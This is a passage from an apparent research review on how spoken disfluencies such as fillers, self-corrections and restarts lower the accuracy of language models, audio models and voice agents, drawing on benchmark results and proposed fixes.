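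So HIVE's 2.6-point loss may occur only when fillers are dense and badly placed. This is the simplest way to reconcile the two results, though the models and benchmarks only partly overlap. Moving HIVE's nine fillers to pause points would show whether their number or their position causes the loss.

### Attention on fillers

As a language model processes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that determines how much that earlier token contributes. The weights add up to 1. Hu and colleagues measured them in Llama-3.1-8B on 80 questions, each in three versions.

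| Measurement | Clean | Prepared talk | Conversational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the prompt | 170 | About 180 | 210 |
| Share of attention on fillers | 0.0029 | 0.0037 | 0.0174 |
| Spread of attention (entropy) | 1.920 | 1.947 | 1.985 |
| Distance of the final internal state from the clean one | | 0.023 | 0.064 |
| Log-probability of the correct multiple-choice answer | −29.0 | −29.4 | −30.2 |

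Every measurement puts the three versions in the same order as their accuracy. The rise in attention on fillers stands out most, at about six times the clean level, but a prompt with more fillers will naturally give them more attention in total. Hu and colleagues describe the new share as disproportionate, yet by token count each filler gets less than an even share. HIVE's conversational questions have eight fillers on average, which would be about 4% of a 210-token prompt, and they receive 1.7% of the attention.

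The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the fillers, because the rewrites changed wording, sentence structure and length too. Removing the fillers from such rewrites did not restore accuracy.

Attention on the relevant facts may be more informative than attention on fillers. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asked five small models for the code. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of neutral padding barely affected Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy. When the padding consisted of sentences in the same format, some giving a different code for the river, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. In the five models, attention on the correct sentence accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, while length accounted for 2% to 8%.

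Qwen2.5-1.5B could lose about half of its attention on the correct sentence before its answers got worse. Liu measured attention in only the eight most relevant parts of each model, so the numbers aren't comparable with HIVE's, but they show that a model can tolerate some distraction. They also suggest that "Liverpool, sorry I mean Cambridge" should be more likely to cause errors than "um", because it contains a competing answer. Liu did not manipulate attention directly and describes the evidence as predictive rather than causal.

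Extra length can lower performance on other tasks. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports performance drops of up to 20% when 30,000 blank-space tokens separate parts of a prompt. HIVE's fillers add a few dozen tokens at most, so length is unlikely to explain the errors they cause.

Zhu and colleagues manipulated attention in prompts with typos. Reducing attention to unusual tokens lowered GSM8K accuracy by up to 31 points. Copying the attention pattern from the clean prompt while leaving the typos in place made three of four models significantly worse. Restoring both the attention and the original tokens recovered 45% to 71% of the loss in three models. The models apparently need to attend to a damaged word to work out what it was. An "um" doesn't stand in for another word, so the same experiment with fillers could easily turn out differently.

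### What the wrong answers look like

The 20 conversational failures that Hu and colleagues read by hand, all from Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, give a more concrete picture.

| What went wrong | Items |
|---|---|
| The model misapplied or dropped a fact | 11 |
| The model lost track of the final question | 5 |
| Its reasoning went astray in another way | 1 |
| The rewrite had changed the problem | 3 |
| Arithmetic slip | 0 |

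One problem involves two DVDs, played 356 and 135 times. The clean version has a separate sentence saying that a DVD can be played 1,000 times before it breaks, and the model correctly calculates how many plays are left:

> (1,000 − 356) + (1,000 − 135) = 1,509

In the conversational version the same fact sits in the middle of a long chain of clauses. The model applies the limit to both DVDs together:

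> 1,000 − (356 + 135) = 509

The arithmetic is correct both times, but the second calculation solves a different problem. In another item, a woman gives an equal amount to each of her four children. The clean version makes clear that she is giving books, but in the conversational version the model takes the amount to be dollars. In the five items where the model lost track of the final question, its intermediate results were correct, but it reported the wrong quantity.

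Hu and colleagues conclude that the run-on grammar itself makes the model attach facts to the wrong things, as in the DVD problem. The evidence for several simpler explanations is weak. Removing all capitals and punctuation from clean questions lowered accuracy by only 1.0 point (±1.4), so missing full stops aren't enough to cause this confusion. Writing numbers as words made no difference, and the questions with the most surprising tokens were not the ones that models got wrong.

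However, the sample is small and comes from one model and one benchmark. None of the 20 failures was an arithmetic slip, but such slips could still account for about one in seven failures overall. There is also no comparison group. Some answers flip when a model reads the clean question a second time, and if those failures also came mostly from misapplied facts, the pattern would be due more to Llama than to conversational wording.

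Most importantly, these were full rewrites, so they don't show what goes wrong when a tester adds fillers to a clean question but keeps its original sentences. Classifying the filler-only failures in the same way would take little work and might settle whether fillers cause the same misreadings.

### Memorised questions

New wording could also stop a model from recalling the solution to a GSM8K problem it saw in training. GSM-Symbolic tests for such recall by changing the names and numbers in the problems, and GSM1k does so by replacing the problems entirely.

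| | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | GSM1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss from spoken rewrites (points) | 8.99 | 8.77 | 7.09 |
| The same loss relative to clean accuracy | 12.5% | 12.9% | 10.9% |

The loss hardly changes on GSM-Symbolic, so models can't be relying mainly on the exact wording or numbers. They could still have memorised the steps of a solution, because the structure of each problem stays the same. GSM1k is the stronger test, because three of the five models scored 7.1 to 8.5 points below their clean GSM8K result on it, but within 2 points of that result on GSM-Symbolic.

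On GSM1k, 79% of the loss remains. This rises to 87% when losses are measured relative to the models' starting scores, because those scores are lower on GSM1k. Hu and colleagues accept that memorisation may explain some of the rest. It seems fair to rule out memorisation as the main cause of the loss from spoken rewrites, but not yet of the loss from fillers alone. The average loss in the table is well above the loss from conversational rewrites alone, so compression must contribute heavily to it.

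### Writing an answer or choosing one

Spoken rewrites did much more harm when a model had to work out an answer than when it chose from a list. On multiple-choice questions, Hu and colleagues found no difference in harm between spoken and typed perturbations.

The answer options may help models correct a misreading. If the DVD problem offered 1,509 but not 509, a model that arrived at 509 would find no matching option, which could lead it to reread the problem. But the benchmarks also differ in subject. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and few of its questions require keeping track of quantities. On MMLU-Pro, the models' clean scores were low, so they had less room to fall. Giving models the same arithmetic problems with and without options would isolate the effect of the options.

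Fillers show no such gap, which is another sign that they cause errors differently from restructured sentences.

Multiple-choice options don't protect against every kind of damage. Zheng and colleagues found that, with randomly re-split tokens, Llama-3.1-8B kept 90.3% of its performance when it wrote its own answers and 85.6% on multiple choice. They suggest that a model writing a longer answer can soon rely on its own normally split text.

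### Does reasoning help?

Hu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on the same 164 GSM8K questions with and without its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Thinking raised clean accuracy from 78.7% to 88.4%. The table gives each mode's loss relative to its own clean accuracy.

| Perturbation | Loss without thinking (points) | Loss with thinking (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters replaced | 7.3 | None measurable |
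| Neighbouring keys hit | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Fillers added | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Prepared talk | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Conversational rewrite | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Compressed question | 27.0 | 33.5 |

The improvement for fillers is about two answers. At HIVE's noise floor, the difference between two runs on 164 questions has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the filler result is consistent with thinking having no effect on the loss.

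Thinking barely reduced the accuracy loss from conversational rewrites, but it raised accuracy on those questions from 72.3% to 82.9%, about as much as on clean ones. Accuracy on compressed questions also rose, from 51.7% to 54.9%, and the loss grew only because accuracy on clean questions rose more. A developer who cares about correct answers should still turn thinking on.

Hu and colleagues argue that thinking repairs perturbations only when they leave the original tokens in place. The first row contradicts this, because thinking repaired letter replacement most completely, even though changing "paper" to "pazer" destroys the original token.

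A better guess is that thinking helps when the model can tell that something is wrong. "Pazer" is visibly a mistake, and the rest of the sentence shows what the word should be. A misattached fact is not visibly wrong, because "509 plays left" looks as sensible as "1,509". This would also explain why thinking doesn't restore a condition that compression has dropped without leaving a visible gap. Zhu and colleagues similarly note that a spell-checker's wrong corrections can be worse than typos, because they produce fluent text with a different meaning.

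Their own results for GPT-5.4 fit this guess less well. With reasoning set to high, the loss from neighbouring-key typos rose from 9.3 to 14.7 points, and the loss from swapped letters rose from 5.0 to 8.7. These typos could change numbers, and reasoning cannot recover a number that has become another plausible one. That might explain why reasoning failed to help in arithmetic, but not why the average loss grew. The averages cover only 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, so chance may have contributed. This test did not include fillers.

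Evidence from agents points to a similar limit. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave tool-using agents ambiguous, contradictory or rambling user instructions, and reports results for seven models both with and without thinking. On τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service tasks, the noise lowered their scores by an average of 7 points without thinking and 8 points with it. The instructions were deliberately difficult and involved more than disfluency, but the results are a reason not to assume that a model that reasons better is also more robust.

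### Can training remove the loss?

Hu and colleagues tried to teach Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the perturbations. They collected its correct answers to clean questions and used LoRA to train it to give the same answers to perturbed versions. They then tested it on data it had not seen in training.

| Version of the model | Clean | Conversational | Prepared talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.9% | 57.2% | 60.2% |
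| Stronger training | 58.0% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Gentler training | 60.3% | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Gentler training that also aligns internal states | 60.2% | 56.5% | 58.2% |

The stronger training closed the gap between clean and conversational questions mostly by making the model worse on clean ones. Accuracy on conversational questions rose by only 1.1 points. Gentler training nearly preserved the clean score, but the loss on conversational questions remained. Penalising attention to fillers didn't help either, which is further evidence that this attention isn't the only cause of the errors.

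Hu and colleagues conclude that lightweight training can't remove the harm, which is a broad claim to base on one model and three settings. Larger experiments with other kinds of noise had slightly more encouraging results for the clean score, but not for the gain.

In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) trained models on about 123,000 instructions, some or all of which were perturbed. The six perturbations included deleting stop words and randomly deleting or inserting words. The inserted words were plausible vocabulary rather than fillers such as "um". On a fully perturbed version of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.2% after training on noisy instructions and 60.7% after training on clean ones. Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.2% and 68.9%. Scores on the unperturbed test did not fall, but the gains on the perturbed one are no larger than the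 spread between runs.

Noisy training data helped Qwen more on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but only by preventing a loss that clean training would have caused. On fully perturbed instructions, Qwen scored 54.9% before this training, 50.6% after clean training, and 54.8% after training with half of the instructions noisy.

Tests of whether training on perturbed examples repairs these errors need a control with ordinary training, because fine-tuning can reduce the errors even without perturbed examples. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026), models without fine-tuning lost an average of 78.2% of their clean performance when given perturbed programming prompts. Fine-tuning on unperturbed examples reduced the loss to 12.8%, and fine-tuning on perturbed examples reduced it to 8.2%, so nearly all of the improvement came from fine-tuning itself.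 One model, DeepSeek-Coder, also scored slightly lower on clean tasks after training with perturbed data (50.0%) than after ordinary fine-tuning (51.5%).

### Can another model clean the prompt?

Cleaning the text before it reaches the model avoids retraining. In HIVE, a language model tidied conversational questions without changing the order of their facts. This recovered roughly 25% to 50% of the lost performance overall, but almost none on GSM8K.

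Kumar and colleagues had more success in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. One model marks the words that seem disfluent. A second model, trained on pairs of disfluent and fluent versions of sentences, uses the marks to rewrite the sentence. The researchers report that this recovered most of the loss in question answering and translation.

They don't simply delete the marked words, because deletion often leaves sentences ungrammatical or incomplete. It would also often remove part of the message, because the marking is imperfect. In real transcripts it caught 95% to 99% of the disfluent words, but 4% to 14% of the words it marked were fluent. It labelled every word correctly in only 33% to 63% of sentences.

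The two results may differ because Kumar and colleagues made most of their roughly 120,000 training pairs by adding disfluencies to fluent text, so the original sentence was usually still there to recover. HIVE's conversational rewrites had reorganised the original sentences, and the cleaning model had instructions but no special training. Translation scores may also overstate the benefit of cleaning, because a faithfully translated "um" lowers them.

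How much of the prompt the cleaner may change also matters. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) found that letting a model correct its own instructions worked better on average than the other repairs tested, though only on classification tasks. When Zhu and colleagues let a model repair whole prompts with typos, it recovered half of the accuracy lost to keyboard errors on GSM8K. On BoolQ, where the question depends on an accompanying passage, the repair lowered accuracy from 73% to 13% because the model rewrote the passage. A developer who adds a cleaning step should therefore also run clean prompts through it to see how many correct answers become wrong.

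## What happens with spoken questions and voice agents?

Software can pass a spoken question to a language model in two ways. In a pipeline, a speech recogniser transcribes the question and a text model reads the transcript. Alternatively, an audio model receives the sound itself. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) calls an audio model "speech-to-speech" if it also produces the spoken reply, and "hybrid" if it writes a reply for a speech synthesiser to read aloud.

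These designs can go wrong in different places. If the recogniser in a pipeline transcribes the wrong city, the text model can't check the recording. An audio model can hear the speaker's tone and timing but must separate the words from the hesitations itself. In a live conversation, either system also has to detect when the speaker has finished, and someone who says "um" and stops to think can sound finished.

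### Self-corrections in written questions

*DISFL-QA* (Gupta, Xu and colleagues, 2021), an early experiment on self-corrections, used text rather than speech. Language experts wrote disfluent versions of questions about Wikipedia passages. They saw the passage and its other questions, so they could choose a false start that the passage also seemed to answer. For example, "In what country is Normandy located?" became "In what country is Norse found no wait Normandy". The passage mentions Norse raiders from Denmark, and a T5 model changed its answer from France to Denmark when given the disfluent version.

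The experts left out "um" and "uh" because software can detect them fairly easily. More than 90% of the disfluencies in the 11,825 questions are therefore corrections or restarts. Each question took about two and a half minutes to write. A second group of raters judged that 96% of the rewritten questions had the same answer as the original and that 88.5% sounded natural. Questions that failed either check were then rewritten.

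T5 was trained for the task on fluent questions only. On disfluent ones, its F1 score, which measures the overlap between the words of its answer and those of the correct one, fell from 89.6 to 61.6 out of 100. Some questions in the test have no answer in the passage, so the model may reply that there is none. It wrongly gave that reply 1,091 times on the disfluent questions, compared with 71 times on the fluent ones. It seldom fell into the trap that the experts had set, as the number of answerable questions for which it picked the wrong words from the passage rose only from 150 to 168. A version of T5 trained without unanswerable questions couldn't make the mistake of replying that there was no answer, and it lost 13 points instead of 28.

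Gupta and colleagues then tried several repairs:

| Repair | F1 on disfluent questions | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | |
| Remove disfluencies with a model trained on telephone conversations | 65.7 | 15% |
| Train T5 on disfluencies inserted by a program | 82.3 | 74% |
| Train T5 on 7,182 questions written by the experts | 86.5 | 89% |
| Have a second T5, trained on the same questions, rewrite each one fluently first | 87.2 | 91% |

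The model trained on telephone conversations can only delete words, which isn't always enough. One question starts by asking who removed "BSkyB's operating license" and then switches to asking who "they" have "their" license from. Deleting the false start leaves "they" with nothing to refer to. In about 10% of the questions, the correction refers back to the abandoned words in this way.

Training worked much better here than it did for HIVE's conversational rewrites. One likely reason is that the same experts wrote the training and test questions, so T5 was trained on the same kinds of correction that appeared in the test. T5 is also an old model trained on a single task, but the experiment shows that training can teach a model to follow a correction.

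### Spoken questions with controlled disfluencies

*VocalBench-DF* makes a similar comparison for speech. The researchers took 2,300 general-knowledge questions, inserted disfluencies by rule, and used the speech synthesiser CosyVoice to read out both versions. They tested 22 audio models and, for comparison, pipelines that combine a speech recogniser with GPT-4o or its smaller version. The table gives relative accuracy, which is accuracy on the disfluent recordings divided by accuracy on the fluent ones. The first three rows are averages over open models grouped by the size of their underlying language model.

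| System | Accuracy on fluent speech | Fillers | Repetitions | Self-corrections | Restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 billion parameters (7 models) | 23.3% | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Over 3 and up to 8 billion (9 models) | 40.2% | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Over 8 billion (5 models) | 49.6% | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o-audio | 61.7% | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Pipeline of Whisper and GPT-4o | 60.7% | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

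Fillers lowered accuracy by about 3, 4 and 3.5 percentage points in the three groups of open models, so the lesser harm they seem to do to larger models is mostly an effect of how harm is measured. These losses are slightly larger than the 2.6-point loss that HIVE's written fillers caused in small models, though the questions and models are different.

The pipeline's relative accuracy also depended on the number of fillers, falling from 0.99 with one or two per question to 0.93 with three to five. The researchers wanted to know how well these systems serve people with speech impairments, so some of their settings are harsher than everyday speech.

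The repetition scores combine repeated words with repeated sounds, which are much harder for the audio models. When only whole words were repeated, as in "France-France", the models' average relative accuracy was 0.95. It fell to 0.72 when the first sound of a word was repeated, and to 0.65 when the repeated sound could be anywhere in the word. Someone who stutters may therefore get many more wrong answers than someone who only repeats whole words.

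The pipeline has the same weakness. At the medium setting, its relative accuracy was 0.99 for repeated words but only 0.69 for sounds repeated anywhere in a word. The recogniser probably turns the extra sounds into wrong words, so GPT-4o has to infer the speaker's meaning from a faulty transcript.

#### Corrections and restarts

To imitate a self-correction, a program puts another question before the real one. The spoken version might be "What is the capital of Italy? No, wait, I mean ..." The smallest models lost almost half of their accuracy on such questions, while the largest open models lost about a tenth. A competing question reduces small models' accuracy far more than an "um" does.

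The averages for restarts are misleading because hardly any model scored near them. Fourteen of the 22 audio models kept between 17% and 29% of their accuracy, and the other eight kept between 87% and 103%. The lower group includes all three versions of Qwen3-Omni, which were among the best open models on fluent speech.

The restarts are also unlike the brief "I just, I want to go" that many people say. The voice first talks about something irrelevant for 28 to 54 seconds, depending on the setting, then says "Let's start over" and asks the question. The researchers think that the failing models fix on the opening words and don't revise their interpretation. But a model that cuts off long recordings would fail in the same way, because it would never receive the question. Both explanations fit the finding that the same fourteen models kept 86% of their accuracy on average when the question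 came first, even though the irrelevant speech that followed was even longer.

Testing the fourteen models on restarts with only two or three seconds of irrelevant speech would show whether the false start or the length of the recording causes the errors. If the models then answered correctly, the length would be the problem. Until someone runs that test, the restart scores are weak evidence that short false starts confuse audio models.

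### Is it better to transcribe first?

Across all the disfluencies and background sounds in *VocalBench-DF*, the audio models' average relative accuracy was 0.82, compared with 0.95 for the pipeline of Whisper and GPT-4o. *VocalBench-DF* concludes that audio models lag behind pipelines. However, most of the audio models contain a language model far weaker than GPT-4o, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of transcription.

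GPT-4o-audio is a fairer comparison because it was about as accurate as the pipeline on fluent speech. It answered 58% of the questions with repetitions correctly, compared with 50% for the pipeline. It was also slightly better with fillers but slightly worse with self-corrections. These results suggest that processing audio directly helps when the sounds are broken up, but makes little difference when the words are clear and the speaker changes the question.

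Transcription also lowers accuracy when the speech is fluent. GPT-4o answered 64.4% of the questions correctly from the original text, 60.7% from Whisper's transcripts, and 58.1% from those of Wav2Vec, an older recogniser. Inserting pauses into the recordings widened the gap between the recognisers: relative accuracy was 0.94 for the Whisper pipeline and 0.78 for the Wav2Vec pipeline. A developer who wants to keep a pipeline should therefore compare recognisers before replacing the whole system.

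The researchers also compare the audio models with a "human score" of 0.97. That score comes from listeners who rated whether they could make out the meaning of a recording. They didn't answer the questions, so the score doesn't measure the same thing as the models' relative accuracy.

### Agents that have to complete a task

A voice agent can understand every word and still cancel the wrong order, so tests of agents look at what the agent did. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) simulates calls to a shop, an airline and a telephone company. Bogavelli and colleagues simulate calls about flights, healthcare staffing and computer support. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of real people instead. "Full-duplex" means that the agent can listen and speak at the same time.

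| | Source of the user's speech | Disfluencies | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues | GPT-4.1 writes the caller's lines, and a synthesiser reads them | Whatever GPT-4.1 writes when asked for fillers and other disfluencies | The company's database ends up in the right state, and the agent tells the caller what it should |
| Bogavelli and colleagues | GPT-5.1 writes the lines, and a synthesiser reads them | Whatever GPT-5.1 writes, or a "forgetful" caller who hesitates a lot | The database ends up in the right state, with separate scores for following the rules and for speaking details correctly |
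| Lin and colleagues | 12 people made 100 recordings | Fillers, pauses, hesitations, false starts and self-corrections | The agent uses exactly the right tools with the right details |

None of the three measures the effect of disfluency on its own.

Ray and colleagues tested three commercial voice agents on 278 tasks, under clean conditions and under realistic ones with noise, accents and interruptions. The agents completed 31% to 51% of the tasks under clean conditions and 26% to 38% under realistic ones. In the shop tasks, the researchers also added one difficulty at a time. On average, accents lowered the completion rate by 10 points, interruptions and similar behaviour by 7, and noise by 4. They didn't test disfluency separately. The instructions to use fillers seem to apply to every condition, so comparing the clean and realistic scores doesn't reveal the fillers' effect. Another run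 with the fillers removed from the caller's lines would show it.

Much of the difference between written and spoken tasks may come from weaker reasoning rather than from speech, so it shouldn't be attributed to disfluency. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in writing, while the best voice agent completed 51%. But GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before it answers, completed only 54% in writing.

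Two raters also examined 91 failed calls and blamed the agent for 77 of them. They classed 29 of those failures as errors of logic and 26 as errors of transcription. Agents often misheard names and email addresses, even when the caller spelled them out, and then couldn't confirm who was calling. A badly placed "um" could have contributed to some of these errors, but the raters had no category for that.

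#### The forgetful caller

Bogavelli and colleagues provide instructions for a simulated caller who would test disfluency more directly. This caller is forgetful, says "um" and "let me think", loses track of what they were saying, and corrects codes partway through, as in "A E 2 B oh wait sorry actually its A F 2 B". Such corrections are demanding because an agent that keeps the "E" will look up the wrong record. But the published experiments use a curt, efficient caller and vary only accent and background noise. The researchers acknowledge that natural disfluencies may be too rare in their simulated speech.

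Running the tests with the forgetful caller wouldn't isolate disfluency either. This caller has a different voice from the standard one and takes long pauses to search for information, so a drop in the completion rate could have several causes. A cleaner comparison would keep the voice and timing the same and change only the words.

The results for accents and noise still matter when choosing between pipelines and speech-to-speech models, because the pipelines were affected more. Under clean conditions, the best pipeline and the best speech-to-speech model completed tasks at almost the same rate, 73.6% and 73.9%. A French accent lowered the completion rate of the seven pipelines by an average of 10 percentage points, while none of the three speech-to-speech models got significantly worse. With an accent and noise together, the pipelines lost 19 points on average and the speech-to-speech models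 lost at most 5.

Transcription errors are the likely cause. Across the seven pipelines, those that transcribed more of the names, dates and codes correctly also completed more tasks, with a correlation of 0.93. A single wrong character in a confirmation code hardly affects the usual measure of transcription errors, but it can stop the agent from finding the booking. A tester who adds fillers to spoken codes should therefore check the codes separately from the rest of the transcript.

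### What real recordings add

Lin and colleagues gave each speaker, native or non-native in English, a situation and asked them to make the request in their own way, mostly into the built-in microphone of an everyday device. Each request needs one or more tools, such as a flight search or a currency converter, and the researchers used imitation tools that always return the same result. To pass, an agent must call exactly the expected tools and fill in every detail correctly. GPT-4o judges whether variants such as "Vegas" for "Las Vegas" are acceptable.

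The table gives the share of requests that each system passed. The numbers in the headings are the smallest counts of recordings that fit the published fractions.

| System | Fillers (29) | Pauses (18) | Hesitations (10) | False starts (12) | Self-corrections (17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 62% | 56% | 70% | 67% | 59% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 62% | 44% | 60% | 42% | 47% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 59% | 50% | 60% | 58% | 35% |
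| Grok | 48% | 33% | 50% | 58% | 29% |
| Ultravox | 41% | 33% | 50% | 25% | 35% |
| Pipeline of Whisper and GPT-4o | 45% | 44% | 60% | 50% | 18% |

On average, the six systems passed 53% of the requests with fillers and 37% of those with self-corrections. Lin and colleagues conclude that agents handle fillers reasonably well but struggle when a speaker changes their mind. This ranking is plausible and agrees with the small models' results in *VocalBench-DF*, but the evidence is limited because, with 17 recordings, a single request accounts for 6 percentage points.

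The bigger problem is the lack of a fluent version of each request to compare against. The recordings with self-corrections contain different tasks from those with fillers, and the tasks vary widely in difficulty. GPT-Realtime passed 96% of the finance requests and 31% of the housing ones. Agents also fail on fluent requests. When one speaker clearly asked to convert dollars into euros, the pipeline converted dollars into dollars. A tester might have blamed a filler word for this error if the speaker had used one.

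A matched design would solve this. *μ-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that talk to several people at once, has 100 scenarios, each with eight versions made by switching three factors on or off. One factor contrasts clean speech, recorded close to the microphone, with speech that contains natural disfluencies, so a tester can compare an agent's results within the same scenario. But the researchers call this factor "acoustic realism", so a tester would have to check that the sound quality doesn't change along with the disfluencies.

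### From a changed mind to a wrong search

One of Lin and colleagues' travel requests shows how a self-correction can lead to a wrong tool call. The speaker asks about a flight to Rome on June 1, then changes the destination to Milan and the date to June 3. With Gemini Live 3.1, events unfolded like this:

1. The speaker named Rome.
2. The agent called the flight search with Rome as the destination, 2.27 seconds before the speaker had finished.
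3. The speaker finished the request, which was now for Milan on June 3.
4. The search for Rome stood, so the agent failed the task.

The pipeline also searched for Rome, but for another reason. It made its first tool call 1.79 seconds after the speaker had finished, late enough to take the correction into account. According to Lin and colleagues, Whisper had finalized its transcript before the correction arrived, so GPT-4o never received the new destination.

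Lin and colleagues write that only GPT-Realtime applied both corrections, but in their own scores Gemini Live 2.5 and Ultravox also got full marks for the details they passed to the tools. Those two lost marks for what they said to the user afterwards. Ultravox interrupted the speaker to talk about updating a passport number.

This example helps explain why a pipeline of Whisper and GPT-4o kept 99% of its accuracy on self-corrections in *VocalBench-DF* but passed only 18% of the requests with self-corrections here. The tasks here are harder, but timing probably explains much of the difference. In *VocalBench-DF*, the question was complete before the system had to answer, so GPT-4o could read all of it and recognize that "no, wait" cancelled the first question. In a live conversation, the software has to guess when the speaker has finished, and a wrong guess can cut off the correction.

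Similarly, an "um" followed by silence doesn't change the request, but it can make an agent act before the speaker has finished. That may be why pauses, which add no misleading words, were the second hardest category on average. A text test can't reveal this failure because a written prompt arrives all at once.

Acting early is sometimes reasonable. On a fluent request that needed three tools, Gemini Live 3.1 answered in 3.9 seconds and GPT-Realtime in 9.2. Grok called a tool before the speaker had finished in 42% of cases, compared with 11% for GPT-Realtime, but Grok usually stayed silent while doing so. A flight search is also easy to repeat. A sensible compromise would be to let an agent search early, repeat the search if the details change, and wait until the speaker has clearly finished before booking or cancelling anything.

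*A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) describes a system that partly works this way. When a speaker pauses during a disfluent request, the system tends to respond with a short phrase such as "Okay, I am here", and it keeps listening while it speaks. It has usually heard the whole request by the time it calls a tool. The drawback is a high interruption rate on Lin and colleagues' recordings. A version of Ultravox that waits for its turn did better on some measures, which the researchers attribute to it not calling tools too early.

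## How realistic and varied are the generated tests?

Generated disfluencies resemble human ones only loosely. HIVE adds fillers at about four times the rate of disfluencies in one set of real customer-service conversations, and a small model told to hesitate puts most of its fillers on the first word of a reply. Test sets can also seem more varied than they are, because a program can turn one question into hundreds of versions that all test the same thing.

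### How often do people hesitate?

*SpokenUS* takes its disfluency rate from real speech. It uses a formula from a 1996 work by the speech researcher Elizabeth Shriberg, which gives the chance that an utterance of L words contains at least one disfluency as 1 − b^L, where b is the chance that a given word has none. For AMEX, a collection of conversations about air travel, b is 0.9453, which is about 5.5 disfluencies per 100 words. A 5-word utterance therefore has a 25% chance of containing at least one, and a 19-word utterance has a 66% chance.

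This rate is only a rough guide. It includes repetitions, restarts and corrections as well as fillers, so the rate for fillers alone must be lower. It also comes from one kind of conversation, recorded in the 1980s, and people may hesitate more when they explain an arithmetic problem aloud than when they book a flight.

Wang and colleagues measured how often models produce disfluencies when told to. They picked 300 points at which the customer replied in 131 calls between a simulated customer and a commercial voice agent, and had three models write new replies there. The instructions asked for disfluencies occasionally, in roughly half of the sentences, or in most of them. Gemini's content filter blocked one reply, which left 299 matched positions. For comparison, the researchers applied Dialpad's random insertion rule to the original replies.

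| Text | Disfluencies per 100 words | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Real air-travel conversations | 5.5 | All kinds |
| HIVE, fillers added to clean questions | 22 | Fillers, per 100 original words |
| HIVE, conversational rewrites | 12 | Fillers |
| Dialpad's rule, weakest to strongest setting | 3.8 to 13.1 | Fillers and repetitions |
| Prompted gpt-4o-mini | 2.0 to 3.8 | Fillers and repetitions |
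| Prompted gpt-5 | 2.6 to 8.2 | Fillers and repetitions |
| Prompted Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 4.5 to 10.8 | Fillers and repetitions |

HIVE's filler rate is the clear outlier. At the rate of the travel conversations, a 41-word question would contain about two disfluencies of any kind, but HIVE inserts about nine fillers. Zhu and colleagues found almost no loss at a rate much closer to that of human speech, so fillers at an ordinary rate may do less harm than HIVE's result suggests.

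For the conversational rewrites, Hu and colleagues based their target filler rate on PodcastFillers, a collection of podcast recordings, or on figures from earlier research when their program couldn't access the recordings. The 5% target was close to the rate in the travel conversations, but the rewriter exceeded it.

*SpokenUS* adds too few disfluencies to long utterances, because its program adds at most one to each. At the AMEX disfluency rate, a person speaking 41 words would produce about two on average.

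Prompted models didn't follow their instructions closely either. When Wang and colleagues asked for disfluencies in most sentences, only 29% of gpt-4o-mini's replies had any, compared with 81% for gpt-5 and 94% for Gemini. Changing the request from "roughly half" of sentences to "most" hardly affected gpt-4o-mini's filler rate, and gpt-5's fell slightly.

The mix of disfluencies was narrow too. With the strongest instruction, gpt-4o-mini produced 35 fillers per 1,000 words but only 3 repetitions, although the prompt gave examples of both. Gemini produced 33 repetitions per 1,000 words, and Dialpad's rule produced 47. Neither the models nor the rule produced longer self-corrections.

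### Where do the disfluencies fall?

Prompted gpt-4o-mini put 63% to 67% of its fillers on the first word of a reply, and Gemini put 53% to 60% there. The share was only 18% to 38% for gpt-5, so not all prompted models put most of their fillers there. Dialpad's rule put 11% to 16% on the first word.

Wang and colleagues consider the rule's placement more natural because speakers also hesitate mid-sentence, for example while searching for a word. But they also cite Shriberg's finding that disfluencies are common at the start of a sentence. They have no figure for human speech, so it's impossible to say whether 14% or 65% is closer to it.

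The paper's examples don't clearly favour the rule. In one call, the agent quotes a fee that the customer remembers differently. gpt-4o-mini's reply begins "Uh, are you sure about that?", while the rule at its strongest setting produces "Are — you uh, sure about uh, that?" Most readers would probably find the first more natural.

Wang and colleagues also measured how evenly the disfluencies were spread over the replies by dividing the variance of the number of disfluencies per reply by the mean. If four replies have one disfluency each, the variance and the ratio are both 0. If one reply has all four, the mean is still 1 but the variance is 3, so the ratio is 3. Independent insertions at a constant rate would give a ratio of about 1.

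The prompted models scored between 0.60 and 1.00. Results from Gemini and gpt-5 were clearly more even than chance would produce, as if the models were meeting a quota in each reply. Two of gpt-4o-mini's three results, however, were compatible with a ratio of 1. The rule scored between 1.15 and 1.29, but the uncertainty intervals at its two weaker settings reach 1.

Wang and colleagues expect human disfluencies to cluster, because people hesitate more when saying something complicated. The rule can produce clusters because a longer reply has more places to insert disfluencies, but it doesn't account for how hard the content is to say. A long, routine reply will therefore get more disfluencies than a short one containing an awkward request.

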